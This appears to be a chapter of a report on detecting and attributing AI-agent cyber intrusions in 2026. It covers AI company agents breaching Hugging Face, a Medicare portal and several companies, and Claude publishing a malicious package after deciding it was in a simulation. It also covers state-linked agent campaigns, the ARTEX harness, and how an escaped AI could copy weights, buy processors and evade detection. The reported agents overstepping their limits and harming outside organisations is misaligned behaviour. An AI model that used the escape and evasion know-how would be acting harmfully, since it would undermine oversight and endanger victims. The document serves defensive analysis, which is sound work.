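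To test such a claim, investigators would have needed connection records from Modal, Organization 1 and OpenAI's cloud provider. Hugging Face could only ask for these records, but the FBI could seek a court order to obtain them. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and Reuters found that the FBI had been alerted before OpenAI realised its agent was involved. An official investigation would therefore have had a fair chance of tracing the intrusion to OpenAI, though probably much later than July 20 and possibly after some logs had expired.

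An operator who wanted to hide could also have deleted evidence. OpenAI preserved the agents' files in the staging account before removing them from public view. A dishonest company could have removed them without preserving them, but it could not have removed every copy. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes how a threat-intelligence team found two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents had left material during the attack. The team's systems listed 544 files and retrieved 510, including attack tools, command output and stolen data. The uploads covered less than nine hours of the four-and-a-half-day campaign. They would have helped show that an AI agent was at work, but the published account does not suggest that they identified OpenAI.

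Without OpenAI's records, outsiders would probably never have learned which models were involved, that about 700 agents took part, or that they had first reached the internet in May. People would have filled the gaps with suspicion. Schneier, a security expert, thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had been Chinese. If the developer had also denied everything, a government would have had little more than a hostname and a list of stolen files to help it decide how to respond. Schneier also asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the American computer-crime law, and compares the case with the Morris worm, another experiment that got out.

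Until July 20, OpenAI said nothing about the intrusion because it did not know what its agents had done. During those days, Hugging Face had the same evidence it would have had if OpenAI had been lying, and it had not publicly named anyone.

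## AI intrusions of 2026 that came to light weeks or months later

Hugging Face detected its intruder within days but could not identify it. AI companies' agents also broke into other organisations in 2026, which learned of the intrusions only when the companies told them, sometimes months later. The Hugging Face intrusion prompted OpenAI and Anthropic to search their agents' old records, where they found these cases.

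### The Medicare portal

Services Australia is the government agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Its Medicare Statistics Reporting Service is a public website where researchers look up aggregate figures. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal model to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the model was supposed to use published statistics but had trouble finding them.

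Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the best chronology, which comes from documents that the government tabled in parliament. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on Friday, June 19, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal. It found that it could run commands on the server through the public interface, without an account or password. It read internal files and wrote at least one of its own.

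OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion internally by August 12. At 2:42 a.m. on September 10, the team emailed Services Australia at an address where the public can report security flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* cites the responsible minister as saying that staff checked this inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. Staff began work on the message about 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office heard of it nine days after the email.

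The widely reported delay of 84 days is counted from June 18 in United States time to September 10 in Australian time. In a single time zone, it is 83 days. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the intrusion and at least another 29 to report it.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee on October 6 that the second delay occurred because the company wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. But the extra weeks did not produce an accurate account. In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, while its apology of September 28, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved, according to IT-Online. A stolen password remains useful until someone changes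 it, and the email gave Services Australia no reason to change any. Kwon now thinks it is better to inform victims even with partial information. That seems right, provided the company also tells them what it has not yet checked.

The account of the other Australian websites also changed. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister describes the agents' contacts with three of them as apparently "entirely normal". OpenAI later reported that a model had obtained software settings and operational logs from the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, and that agents had used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system in Victoria. The company found no access to individual medical or crime records.

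In early October, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also accessed non-public historical bushfire data through a New South Wales government website. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* says new real-time alarms allowed OpenAI to alert the state to a hack within 48 hours. If that hack was the bushfire intrusion, the alarms cannot explain the quick alert. That intrusion also took place in June, so the 48 hours would count from its discovery in old records more than three months later.

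### Three organisations entered by Claude

Anthropic began its search on Thursday, July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic had found three cases by the next day and notified the victims on Monday, July 27. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30.

All three cases began as capture-the-flag exercises, hacking tests in which a model has to find a piece of text hidden on another machine. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environments, had left the machines connected to the internet. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access.

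In the first case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued the attack.

In the second case, documents in the exercise included instructions for a made-up company's developers to install a Python package that did not exist. Claude Mythos 5 wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems that Claude had not chosen downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs packages to check them for malware. The code sent the scanner's credentials to a collection point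 that Claude had set up, and Claude used them to enter more of the security company's systems.

In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's web application. It read credentials from an exposed debugging page and used SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where the application expects ordinary text. The model stopped when it worked out that the machine was unrelated to the exercise.

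Anthropic had reached two of the three victims by July 30, and neither had noticed anything. It also wrote more broadly that "the affected organizations had not detected the activity", though the third had not replied. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, which had happened before the other three.

### The delays compared

Similar cases involved Google and Meta. Google confirmed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' networks in May, and the Meta case was in August. The table marks details of these cases as unconfirmed where there is no reliable source. Delays are calculated from the dates and given as a range where only the month is known.

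| Intrusion | When | Who noticed first | Did the victim have an alert? | When the victim was told | Delay | What the agent accessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 19 | OpenAI, by August 12 | None known | September 10 | 83 days | Internal files, credentials, aggregate statistics |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | Earliest in April | Anthropic, by July 24 | No at two; unknown at the third | July 27; one not reached by July 30 | 88 to 117 days for the earliest | Credentials; at one company, several hundred database rows |
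| Fourth case (Anthropic) | Before the other three | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed; public in September | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed; Google confirmed the case in September | 93 to 152 days until Google's confirmation | Unconfirmed |
| Meta case | August or earlier | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

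Anthropic notified its victims three days after finding the last of the three cases, and two of those days were a weekend. OpenAI took nearly ten times as long to write to Services Australia. OpenAI had far more records to search, but it had already found this case. Tom's Hardware noted that on September 16 OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports, none of which appeared to mention the Medicare intrusion. Under the framework, cases that affect outsiders go on a "Slow Track", though OpenAI also promises an initial notice as soon as possible.

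A victim that is notified late can also lose its evidence. Logs are commonly kept for 90 days, so a warning on day 83 leaves one week to save the records of the intrusion. Under that limit, a victim that Claude entered in early April would have lost those records by July 27. It would then have to rely on the AI company's account of what happened, which in the Medicare case was at first wrong about the credentials.

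### Why the victims missed the intrusions

The Medicare portal is open to the public, so the agent's first requests were ordinary use. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal had repeatedly refused the agent before it found a way around. But public websites routinely refuse requests, and a refusal suggests that the defence is working. The stronger sign was that the reporting interface began to run commands, but somebody would have had to monitor the server's own activity to see this. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese wants the investigation to examine why government systems did not detect the breach. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

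At some of the other sites, the agents used valid credentials. The Victorian system accepted the exposed key, and the crime statistics bureau's public tool gives every visitor's browser the credentials it needs to request data. A login record is little help when the site gives everyone a valid credential. The methods were also ordinary, so a rule that looks for unusual malware would have had little to match. Anthropic describes weak passwords and pages that required no login, and Kwon called the Medicare breach "not super-sophisticated".

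The visits were also short, which made them harder to notice. The Medicare intrusion appears to have taken about an hour, before dawn in Australia. Suppose a victim has a 5% chance of noticing an intruder on any given day, independently of the other days. By the telescope formula, it will notice a one-day visit 5% of the time and a 30-day stay 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%, of the time. The days are not really independent, since a victim with poor monitoring has poor monitoring every day, but a spy who stays for weeks still gives the defender more chances than an agent that gets its answer and leaves. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no sign that the model had set up lasting access to the portal. If that is right, a later search would have had no implant to find.

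A ransom demand or a leak was also unlikely to alert the victims. These agents were looking for a statistic or the solution to an exercise, and the data they took stayed in the companies' records, so it was unlikely to turn up for sale.

Outsiders did detect part of one attack. PyPI's security systems automatically removed Claude's package after about an hour, but the removal did not alert the owners of the 15 systems that had already run it or show that an AI agent had published it. Even a victim that noticed an intrusion might have struggled to trace it. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, OpenAI's agents retrieved data through other companies' browsing and download services, so the institute's logs may contain only those companies' addresses.

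### Searching old records

A retrospective log review is a search of stored records for incidents that nobody noticed at the time. Here the AI companies searched transcripts and other records of their agents' actions for contact with outside systems. Victims can search their own logs too, but they need to know what to look for.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to intrusions, about one in 23,500. An automatic check that caught all six and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would raise 147 alarms, of which only six (4%) would be genuine. A small team could read those 147 transcripts in a few days, but the same check applied to a billion runs would produce a million false alarms.

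OpenAI's search is closer to that size, covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". According to Information Age, the review covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses about 7,000 graphics processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that it goes back to November 2025. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* says staff are working back month by month, using AI models to help look for unauthorised access to websites, changes to them, and the use of passwords and other credentials.

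By early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. TechCentral.ie's *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* explains that a notice does not necessarily mean that an agent compromised a system, because OpenAI also sends one when it finds a possible weakness. A false alarm creates some work for the recipient, but without a notice, a real weakness could go unfixed.

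Such a review can miss an intrusion if it searches the wrong records. Anthropic's July search covered only hacking tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. The Medicare agent was answering a question about public spending, so a search limited to hacking tests would have missed it. The July search missed Anthropic's fourth case, which it either overlooked or did not cover. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian committee that the company had since searched "hundreds of millions of transcripts" for similar breaches of Australian government sites and found none.

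An agent's explanations can mislead a reviewer. While preparing the malicious package, Mythos 5 noted in its reasoning that publishing it on the real internet would be wrong, then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. A search for agents that knowingly attacked real companies might miss this run. The addresses an agent contacted and the commands it ran are better evidence, since they don't depend on whether the agent thought its surroundings were real.

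As in the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic had only a partial view of the victims' machines. It could learn what the package did there only from what the code sent back or what the owners later reported. It can also be hard to judge whether access was permitted. OpenAI could not tell whether the Victorian health data should have been accessible, because that depended on the agency's rules. In such cases the company has to ask the organisation, even if this means admitting to a possible intrusion.

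Outsiders cannot yet check how thorough either company's search was. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing a review by METR, which would have access to all the transcripts. OpenAI says that its monitoring would now catch a case like the Medicare intrusion while it was happening, but this claim has the same weakness as its claim about Hugging Face.

### A software maintainer who refused the code

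The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions on live systems in 10 of 122 test runs. A software maintainer, the person who decides which changes from others to accept into a program, stopped one attempt by refusing malicious code.

Like the FireEye employee who said that the second phone was not theirs, the maintainer detected the problem by recognising that something was wrong, and did not need to know whether an AI was responsible. PyPI, by contrast, lets anyone publish a new package without human approval, and Claude's code ran on 15 systems before automatic checks removed it.

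Human review stops a harmful code change only if someone has to approve the change, has time to read it and can recognise the harm. Many maintainers are volunteers, and an agent can write convincing code faster than they can read it. The agent can also submit the same change to many projects, and it needs only one maintainer to accept.

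## State-linked intrusions with AI agents: Taiwan and ARTEX

OpenAI and Anthropic eventually notified most of the organisations their agents had broken into. Spies and criminals don't tell their victims, so someone else has to discover the intrusion. In several cases in 2026, researchers found intrusions because the attackers had left their own working files open to the internet.

### Twelve waves against Taiwan's government

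In early July 2026, AI agents attacked Taiwanese government systems for four days. Dream, an Israeli security company, published the main account on August 12 without naming the country. Dream had found the attackers' files rather than the intrusion itself. According to Tom's Hardware, the company came across the files in an online archive of about 160 megabytes while tracking hacking groups in general. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты самостоятельно провели 12 волн атак на госсистемы Тайваня, взломав 85 аккаунтов*, a Russian-language article based on Dream's report, dates the find to early July and gives the number of files as 1,395.

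The attackers built their system on Hermes and OpenClaw, two open-source harnesses. The agents were labelled A to Q in the files. Up to eight worked at once, each with its own job, such as guessing passwords or studying government suppliers. They attacked in 12 waves and used the results of each to plan the next.

The agents began with one portal. They read the code it sends to every visitor's browser, found the addresses of related services in it and then mapped 21 connected systems. They got employees' names from an unprotected interface. They then opened 12 accounts by trying passwords based on employee identifiers. The patterns they found helped them open 73 more. Of these 85 accounts, 84 also gave access to an internal system, because the shared login did not require a second proof of identity. The agents copied at least 2,564 personnel records. They also uploaded a web shell, a small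 program that lets an outsider run commands on a web server, but another login check prevented it from running.

The harness kept a running estimate of the probability that each suspected flaw was real, starting at 50%. It treated a flaw as confirmed above 95% and dropped it below 30%. In one case, a server took 21 seconds to answer, and the agents interpreted the delay as a sign that it had run their command. They tested again and found that the server had only been waiting for a mail system. Because of such checks, the archive is probably a more reliable record of what the agents achieved than the notes Claude kept in the 2025 espionage campaign, though it is still the attackers' own record.

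Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the attack on August 13. The ministry said its own monitoring units had detected the attack and a national institute had issued alerts from July 20, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July*. If the campaign took place in the first days of July, the alerts began about two weeks later. Dream had also notified a government in the region, but it is unclear whether it did so before the alerts began.

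Dream calls the attack nearly autonomous, while the ministry says the hackers combined manual work with AI agents. Both descriptions could be accurate, because the agents' files might not record what a person did by hand on another machine. Cris Thomas of the code security company Semgrep pointed out that somebody had to choose the target.

Taiwan's government named no culprit, and the ministry said only that the attack showed clear characteristics of an "overseas source". Dream did not name a group, but thought a link to China highly probable because the operators' internal communications were in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. But Singapore also uses that script, and an operator can tell a model to write in any language. Even if the operators were Chinese, the script would not show that they worked for the Chinese state.

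The campaign's size is also weak evidence of state involvement. On November 4, Acronis' *BOSSAI* described a single operator who used 12 agents against organisations, including Taiwan's emergency services, in 11 countries.

### Counting ARTEX consoles

A Chinese security engineer released the attack harness ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026. He presented it as a tool for authorised security tests and withdrew it on October 8 after reports of abuse. By then people had copied it more than 12,000 times, according to researchers cited in Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026). The FBI warned in an alert on November 13 that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August. In some intrusions they went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

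An operator controls ARTEX through a web console on the server where the harness runs. Unless the operator restricts access, anyone who knows the address can load the console. Censys and similar search engines scan internet addresses and store the replies, which may include a page title, a certificate or a piece of text. To count consoles, a researcher identifies a reply that only ARTEX gives and searches the stored replies for it. This is signature detection applied to the attacker's machine. Unlike a network telescope, which records scans sent by attackers, this method relies on scans sent to them, so an attacker who scans nothing is as easy to find as one who scans constantly.

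Shivam's *ARTEX explained* reports that a Check Point study published on November 5 found 2,557 systems that had hosted an ARTEX console at some time, of which 1,608 were still publicly reachable. The FBI gives a similar figure of more than 1,600, which The Vanguard USA attributes to another security firm, Censys. Either the two firms independently reached similar totals, or reporters credited one count to different firms.

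The count does not show how many attackers there are. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* points out that it does not establish how many consoles served criminal purposes. Some may belong to legitimate testers or to researchers studying the tool, and one attacker may run several. The search also misses consoles behind firewalls, so the FBI said the true number was probably much higher. A careful intelligence service would hide its console, so careless users are probably overrepresented among the exposed ones. Check Point read the databases of ten badly configured consoles and found several groups that were after money, but those ten are 0.6% of the reachable consoles and do not show that few spies use ARTEX.

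Exposed consoles can also show which model an attacker uses, which is rarely clear from a victim's logs. ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to one the operator chooses. In the attackers' installations that the FBI describes, Chinese models were the most common, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash models. The 2025 campaign that Anthropic uncovered ran on Claude, so the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was wrong to say on television that AI attacks all come from Chinese models. A model's country of origin is also very weak evidence of the operator's, because people anywhere can use DeepSeek.

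### One tool, many users

The table lists groups that investigators have linked to ARTEX. Most details come from iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*, and the entry for Storm-3358 comes from Freedom Bunker.

| Group | Who identified it | Targets | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940, "China-state aligned" | Microsoft | More than 2,250 customer environments, through a backup service | At least 162 compromised |
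| Vapor Panda, Chinese espionage group | CrowdStrike | More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | At least nine compromised |
| Storm-3358, criminals based in Cambodia | Microsoft | Banks and other financial firms | No figure given |
| A Chinese-speaking attacker | Not named | Three South Korean banks | Data on about 67,000 people exposed |
| A South Korean gang | South Korean police | More than 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records stolen; seven arrests |

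The Storm-0940 attack in October began with ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a service that companies use to back up their Microsoft 365 data. The attackers took over application identities, which are accounts that belong to programs, and used them to try to sign in to the customers' environments. Each customer would have seen a login from an apparently approved program. Microsoft, which runs the login service for all of them, was much better placed to see the attempts as one campaign. It said the attack did not exploit a flaw in its own systems.

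Some reports count attempted break-ins as successful ones. The Vanguard USA says the attackers gained access to more than 2,250 customers' environments, but IBTimes UK reports that this was the number they tried to enter. The security firm Huntress identified at least 162 that they compromised, about 7% of the total. The Vanguard USA also says Vapor Panda breached about 140 targets in 11 days, while iAfrica reports at least nine compromised organisations. The lower figure seems safer to use, because iAfrica lists it separately from the number of organisations attacked.

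Therefore, if an investigator finds traces of ARTEX on a server, the intruder could be a spy, a bank thief or someone else who downloaded a copy. Microsoft and CrowdStrike must have had other evidence to name particular groups, but the published summaries do not describe it.

### The breaches at the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department

In the most serious accusation involving ARTEX, the *New York Times* reported on December 4, 2026, that US officials suspected hackers tied to China of using it to enter several agencies' systems, including sensitive CIA and FBI networks. The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* adds that the FBI and CISA declined to comment.

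The Agriculture Department was also breached, in mid-November. HeadTopics' *US Officials Link China-Backed Hackers to AI-Driven Attacks*, a summary of other outlets' reporting, says that the department had to reset all its database passwords and that staff lost access to systems for farm loans. This is based on the department's internal emails, which the news site Nextgov published. The emails show that there was a breach and how much disruption it caused, but the password reset doesn't help identify the attacker, because stolen passwords have to be reset whoever took them.

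The same summary says that forensic data pointed to ARTEX, and that officials became more confident after linking the techniques to the group that entered the CIA. None of that data is public. The FBI's November 13 alert does not support the attribution either, since according to IBTimes UK it names no government department that attackers breached with ARTEX. The Asian Age's *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in FBI, CIA Breaches Using AI* says that the full extent of the breaches is unclear, and that officials have not established whether the activity differed much from earlier Chinese espionage.

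China denies the accusation. In a statement carried by The Straits Times, a spokesperson for its Washington embassy said that Beijing opposes hacking and acts against it under its laws, and objected to the use of cybersecurity to smear China. Beijing routinely denies such charges, so the statement is weak evidence of innocence. But the American case relies on unnamed officials. When the authorities seized QTFY's domains in August, they published an affidavit about who paid the group and who belonged to it. Outsiders have no comparable evidence in this case. A Chinese espionage operation is plausible given the earlier record, but the public evidence supports no more than suspicion. The role of ARTEX is also unproven.

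### What operators' mistakes reveal

Investigators get much better evidence when an attacker exposes a whole workspace. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published such a case on July 30, 2026. The operator ran DeepSeek in the Hermes harness and sent it orders through the messaging app Telegram. After one order, the agent started a file server in the operator's home directory instead of a separate folder. This exposed the settings, access keys, target lists, command history and the agent's session logs.

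In a logged session from May 7, the agent tried to find and attack vulnerable software on its own. It first looked at Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. Using FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected devices, it found 84 installations, but its attack failed because the one vulnerable target did not have the required settings. The agent then compared ten product families and chose n8n, a program for automating office tasks. FOFA listed 25,209 n8n systems in China. The agent sampled about 100, probed roughly 40 and found three running a vulnerable version. The attack also required a form that was open without a login, and the agent found none.

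The operator had more success by hand, stealing data from three organisations through one flaw and running commands on 11 servers through another. An analyst who knew only that the operator used an AI agent might well have attributed these break-ins to the agent, but the files showed that the agent had failed. They also showed that the agent's search probed about 40 addresses, so Unit 42's claim that the agent did "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes" seems exaggerated.

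Unit 42 used the exposed files and the operator's public GitHub projects to trace the activity to one person in Zhuhai, in southern China. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* says the campaign was not a state programme. The targets alone could have misled an investigator. The agent attacked Chinese systems, which would be strange for a Chinese intelligence service. But the operator also spent several days attacking a Malaysian government body by hand, which looks much more like espionage.

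Even this record had gaps. The operator had deleted a file of addresses for a mass attack, so the number of victims is unknown. He had also set Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to limit what it stored on his machine. That setting does not affect OpenAI's own records. Before Unit 42 shared its findings, OpenAI had disabled an account that it believes was linked to the campaign.

Other operators made similar mistakes. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* describes three open directories that the security company Hunt.io found on a server in Hong Kong from July 9 to 13. The attack was still under way, and the agent was exploring the ministry's network in a mode that does not ask the operator to approve each command. The files included a previously unreported implant, "Hades", so defenders could look for it while the operator was still using the server.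 Trend Micro learned from leaked conversations with an agent that a group had compromised six Mexican government bodies between December 27, 2025 and January 4, 2026. Another company's indicators of compromise later confirmed that the two companies were describing the same group.

These cases are weak evidence of how careful operators use agents, because researchers find the ones who make mistakes. Unit 42 argues that agents also create new opportunities for mistakes. In the case it studied, the operator was otherwise fairly cautious, but the agent chose the wrong directory.

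### Telling an agent from a script or a person

Most victims never see the attacker's files and have to judge from their own logs. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) tries to show that they can, using an intrusion that the cloud security company Sysdig recorded on May 10, 2026. The intruder entered through a known flaw in marimo, a program for writing and running Python code in a browser. It took two cloud credentials from the machine and used them to obtain a login key from Amazon's store of secrets. With that key it opened eight sessions on a gateway server and copied an internal database, all in 113 seconds.

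Clark accepts that a script could also have been this fast. He asks whether somebody wrote the commands beforehand or a language model composed them during the attack. The signs he considers are the intruder's pace, the way its commands fitted the victim, a stray planning remark and the format of the commands.

The pace is weaker evidence than Clark suggests. He describes a "sub-second cadence" across six addresses, but his timeline shows eight sessions in 113 seconds, or one about every 14 seconds. A person could paste prepared blocks of commands that quickly. The six addresses came from a relay service that can route each connection differently, whoever is using it. Clark also says the whole attack took under an hour, but his timeline runs for 68 minutes. About 62 of those minutes passed between the start of the credential theft and the first use of a stolen credential, so a person may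 have moved the credentials from one tool to the next.

The commands were specific to the victim. The intruder used a database password it had just read in a file, and it requested a secret from a list it had received 20 seconds earlier. A fixed script could not have contained either value. Clark concedes that a script could extract such values if its author had foreseen the format, and a skilled person routinely does the same.

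Clark found it more revealing that the intruder copied a table called "credential". Several of the other tables the intruder requested match Langflow's database, but Langflow has no table of that name, so he thinks a model guessed it from general knowledge. However, the intruder had requested a list of the database's tables eight seconds earlier and could have read the name there. In that case, the step shows only that the intruder used the reply.

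One block of commands began with a remark in Chinese that means "See what else we can do". The remark is consistent with a person or an AI system choosing the next step during the attack, and Clark argues that a prepared script has no inner monologue. But it does not prove that the choice happened then, because programmers and models both put comments in the scripts they write.

The format of the commands is better evidence. The intruder put separators between results, cut long results to 30 or 40 lines and discarded error messages. A person at a terminal does not need the separators, and a script would normally save the full results to a file. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so short, clearly divided results suit it. Clark says any one of these habits could appear in a human's script, but together they clearly indicate AI.

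That conclusion depends on the habits being independent. Suppose that agents run one in ten such intrusions, and that a given habit appears in 80% of agents' sessions and 10% of others. Seeing the habit raises the chance that an agent ran the intrusion from 10% to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%. A second, independent habit with the same frequencies raises it to about 88%. If both habits always come from the same template, the chance stays at 47%. A person who asks a chatbot for commands and pastes them into a terminal would also produce all the habits together. Sysdig's logs make it likely that a model wrote the commands, but they are weaker evidence that no person relayed them.

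Recovery from errors can help to rule out a fixed script, but the commands that Clark published include no clear example. Where the agents' own files survive, the recovery was often invisible to the victims. When Unit 42's agent gave up on Langflow and moved to n8n, the owner of an n8n server would have seen little more than a check of the software's version. The Taiwan agents changed their guesses after the first 12 passwords worked, as a competent human attacker would.

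To distinguish an AI agent from both a person and a script, an analyst needs to see speed and adaptation in the same step. The most useful measurement is probably the time between an unexpected result and a response that fits it. If an intruder repeatedly answers unfamiliar errors with suitable new commands within a second or two, it is too fast to be a person, and a script could do the same only if its author had foreseen every error. The ARTEX agents that rewrote their code after errors come closer to this standard than Sysdig's intruder does. An agent can defeat the test by waiting before it answers. It is also hard to tell from ordinary logs what a script's author might have foreseen, but the owner of a decoy server can make it return results that the author would be unlikely to expect.

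## Finding the computers on which an escaped AI would run

An AI agent can hide its tools and addresses from a victim, but its model has to run on somebody's processors. An AI system that had escaped from its developer and had no operator would need either a copy of its model and machines powerful enough to run it, or stolen access to a model that someone else runs. It would probably need money too. To get these things, it would have to deal with cloud companies, network carriers or payment services, which might notice it even if its victims did not.

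A report from March 2026 uses the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" for AI systems that could run a whole hacking campaign without supervision and match the work of about ten experienced hackers over several months with up to $1 million. The researchers expect such a system to do five things if it has no operator: set up the computers it runs on, coordinate its copies, obtain processors and money, avoid detection and shutdown, and adapt to new obstacles. An operator could do some of this for it but would risk leaving evidence of their identity.

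Like Irregular, the researchers suggest watching for sequences of actions, such as how an agent combines its tools, what it does after a failure and how it checks that it has gained access. Defenders could learn these sequences by running similar agents in controlled tests. They could also work out from what an agent needs which traces it would leave. The researchers concede that reliable signatures may not exist. The report also calls for cloud companies to share evidence with security firms, AI developers and governments.

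### Copying the model

A model's files consist mostly of its parameters, the numbers set during training. The files of a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in 8 bits (one byte), take up about 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. A connection that carries 1 gigabit (10^9 bits) per second copies them in 8 × 10^12 / 10^9 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits per second, copying them takes about 9 days. The table gives the same calculation for some smaller models that anyone can download, and for one of Volt Typhoon's programs.

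| File | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 1 trillion parameters, 8 bits each | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters, 16 bits each | 812 gigabytes | 1.8 hours | 7.5 days |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters, compressed | 19.9 gigabytes | 2.7 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters, compressed | 3.8 gigabytes | 31 seconds | 51 minutes |
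| Volt Typhoon malware | 6.25 megabytes | 0.05 seconds | 5 seconds |

A carrier could notice a terabyte-sized transfer, but companies routinely send terabytes of backups and video, so size alone is weak evidence that a model is being copied. A large transfer is much more suspicious if it comes from a machine that stores an AI developer's model and goes to an address the developer does not know. The developer can recognise such a transfer more easily than the carrier can, and it can also limit how much data may leave its data centre. Under a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, copying a 1-terabyte model would take 100 days.

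This signal is strongest when the first copy leaves the developer. Once an AI system had a copy in a commercial cloud, it could make more there without sending anything across a carrier's network. If the model is open-weight, the AI system could download it from the same public sites as everyone else, and would only need to transfer its harness and notes, which are far smaller.

Small models weaken the signal further. The compressed 32-billion-parameter model in the table fits on a single high-end gaming card, and its 20-gigabyte download is about the size of a video game's. Small models are usually less capable, but the March report cites an estimate that a gaming card can run models about as good as the best from six to 12 months earlier. If that continues, a model that needs a data centre when it escapes could have equally capable successors running on home computers a year later.

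### What cloud companies and payment services could see

Nvidia's H100 AI processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding a 1-terabyte model takes at least 13 H100s. According to the March report, a first setup would probably use tens to hundreds of H100s or their equivalents, and a similar number of ordinary rented machines for the agents to work on.

A cloud company can see which processors a customer rents and how heavily the customer uses them. A sudden jump in use is a useful sign of a stolen account, especially if its owner has never rented AI processors before. But a new account that runs a large model day and night looks like one belonging to any AI start-up. An AI system could also spread itself over many accounts and replace those it lost, so closing one would achieve little unless the company could link it to the others, as Anthropic linked the accounts of the spies who used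 Claude.

Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies, warns in Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026) that an AI system could arrange to run on an outside company's computers, where its developer could not turn it off. The people paying for those computers might not know it was there. In that case the bill would be the best chance of finding it, because somebody would eventually ask what the processors were being used for.

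An AI system trying to pay for its own computers would have trouble opening a bank account, since banks have to verify the person or company opening it. Cloud companies mostly check only whether the payment details work. In tests published in 2025, AI agents could rent machines through a provider's interface but could not pass identity checks. Those results are weak evidence about current models, and an AI system might pass the same checks by using a stolen identity or paying someone to help.

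Cryptocurrency avoids this difficulty because anyone can create a wallet without proving who they are. x402, a payment system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, lets software buy computing time directly. One seller, Hyperbolic, has claimed to have hundreds of H100s for rent, which would be enough for the setup described in the March report. Most cryptocurrencies record every payment on a public ledger, so investigators could follow stolen money to a seller of computing time and ask which machines it paid for. They would have to act quickly, because thieves can launder large sums within days. North Korean hackers who stole $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit laundered $160 million of it within 48 hours.

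A payment service could also notice one wallet paying for many cloud accounts, or an account that receives stolen money and immediately spends it on processors. The service could not tell whether the customer was a criminal or an AI system, but it could freeze the money either way. If the AI system bought processors instead of renting them, it would need people to receive and install them, and those people could be witnesses.

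### Stolen access to someone else's model

Most of these signals disappear if the AI system steals access to a model that is already running, which security firms call LLMjacking. Help Net Security reports that in some of the cases Mandiant handled in 2026, the fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and in the worst ones they reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse. Few account holders would overlook such a bill, but a thief who used less could stay hidden much longer. The model's provider could detect the theft earlier if a key was suddenly used from new addresses or for a new kind of work. Even so, the criminals in Anthropic's September report used one stolen key for about three weeks.

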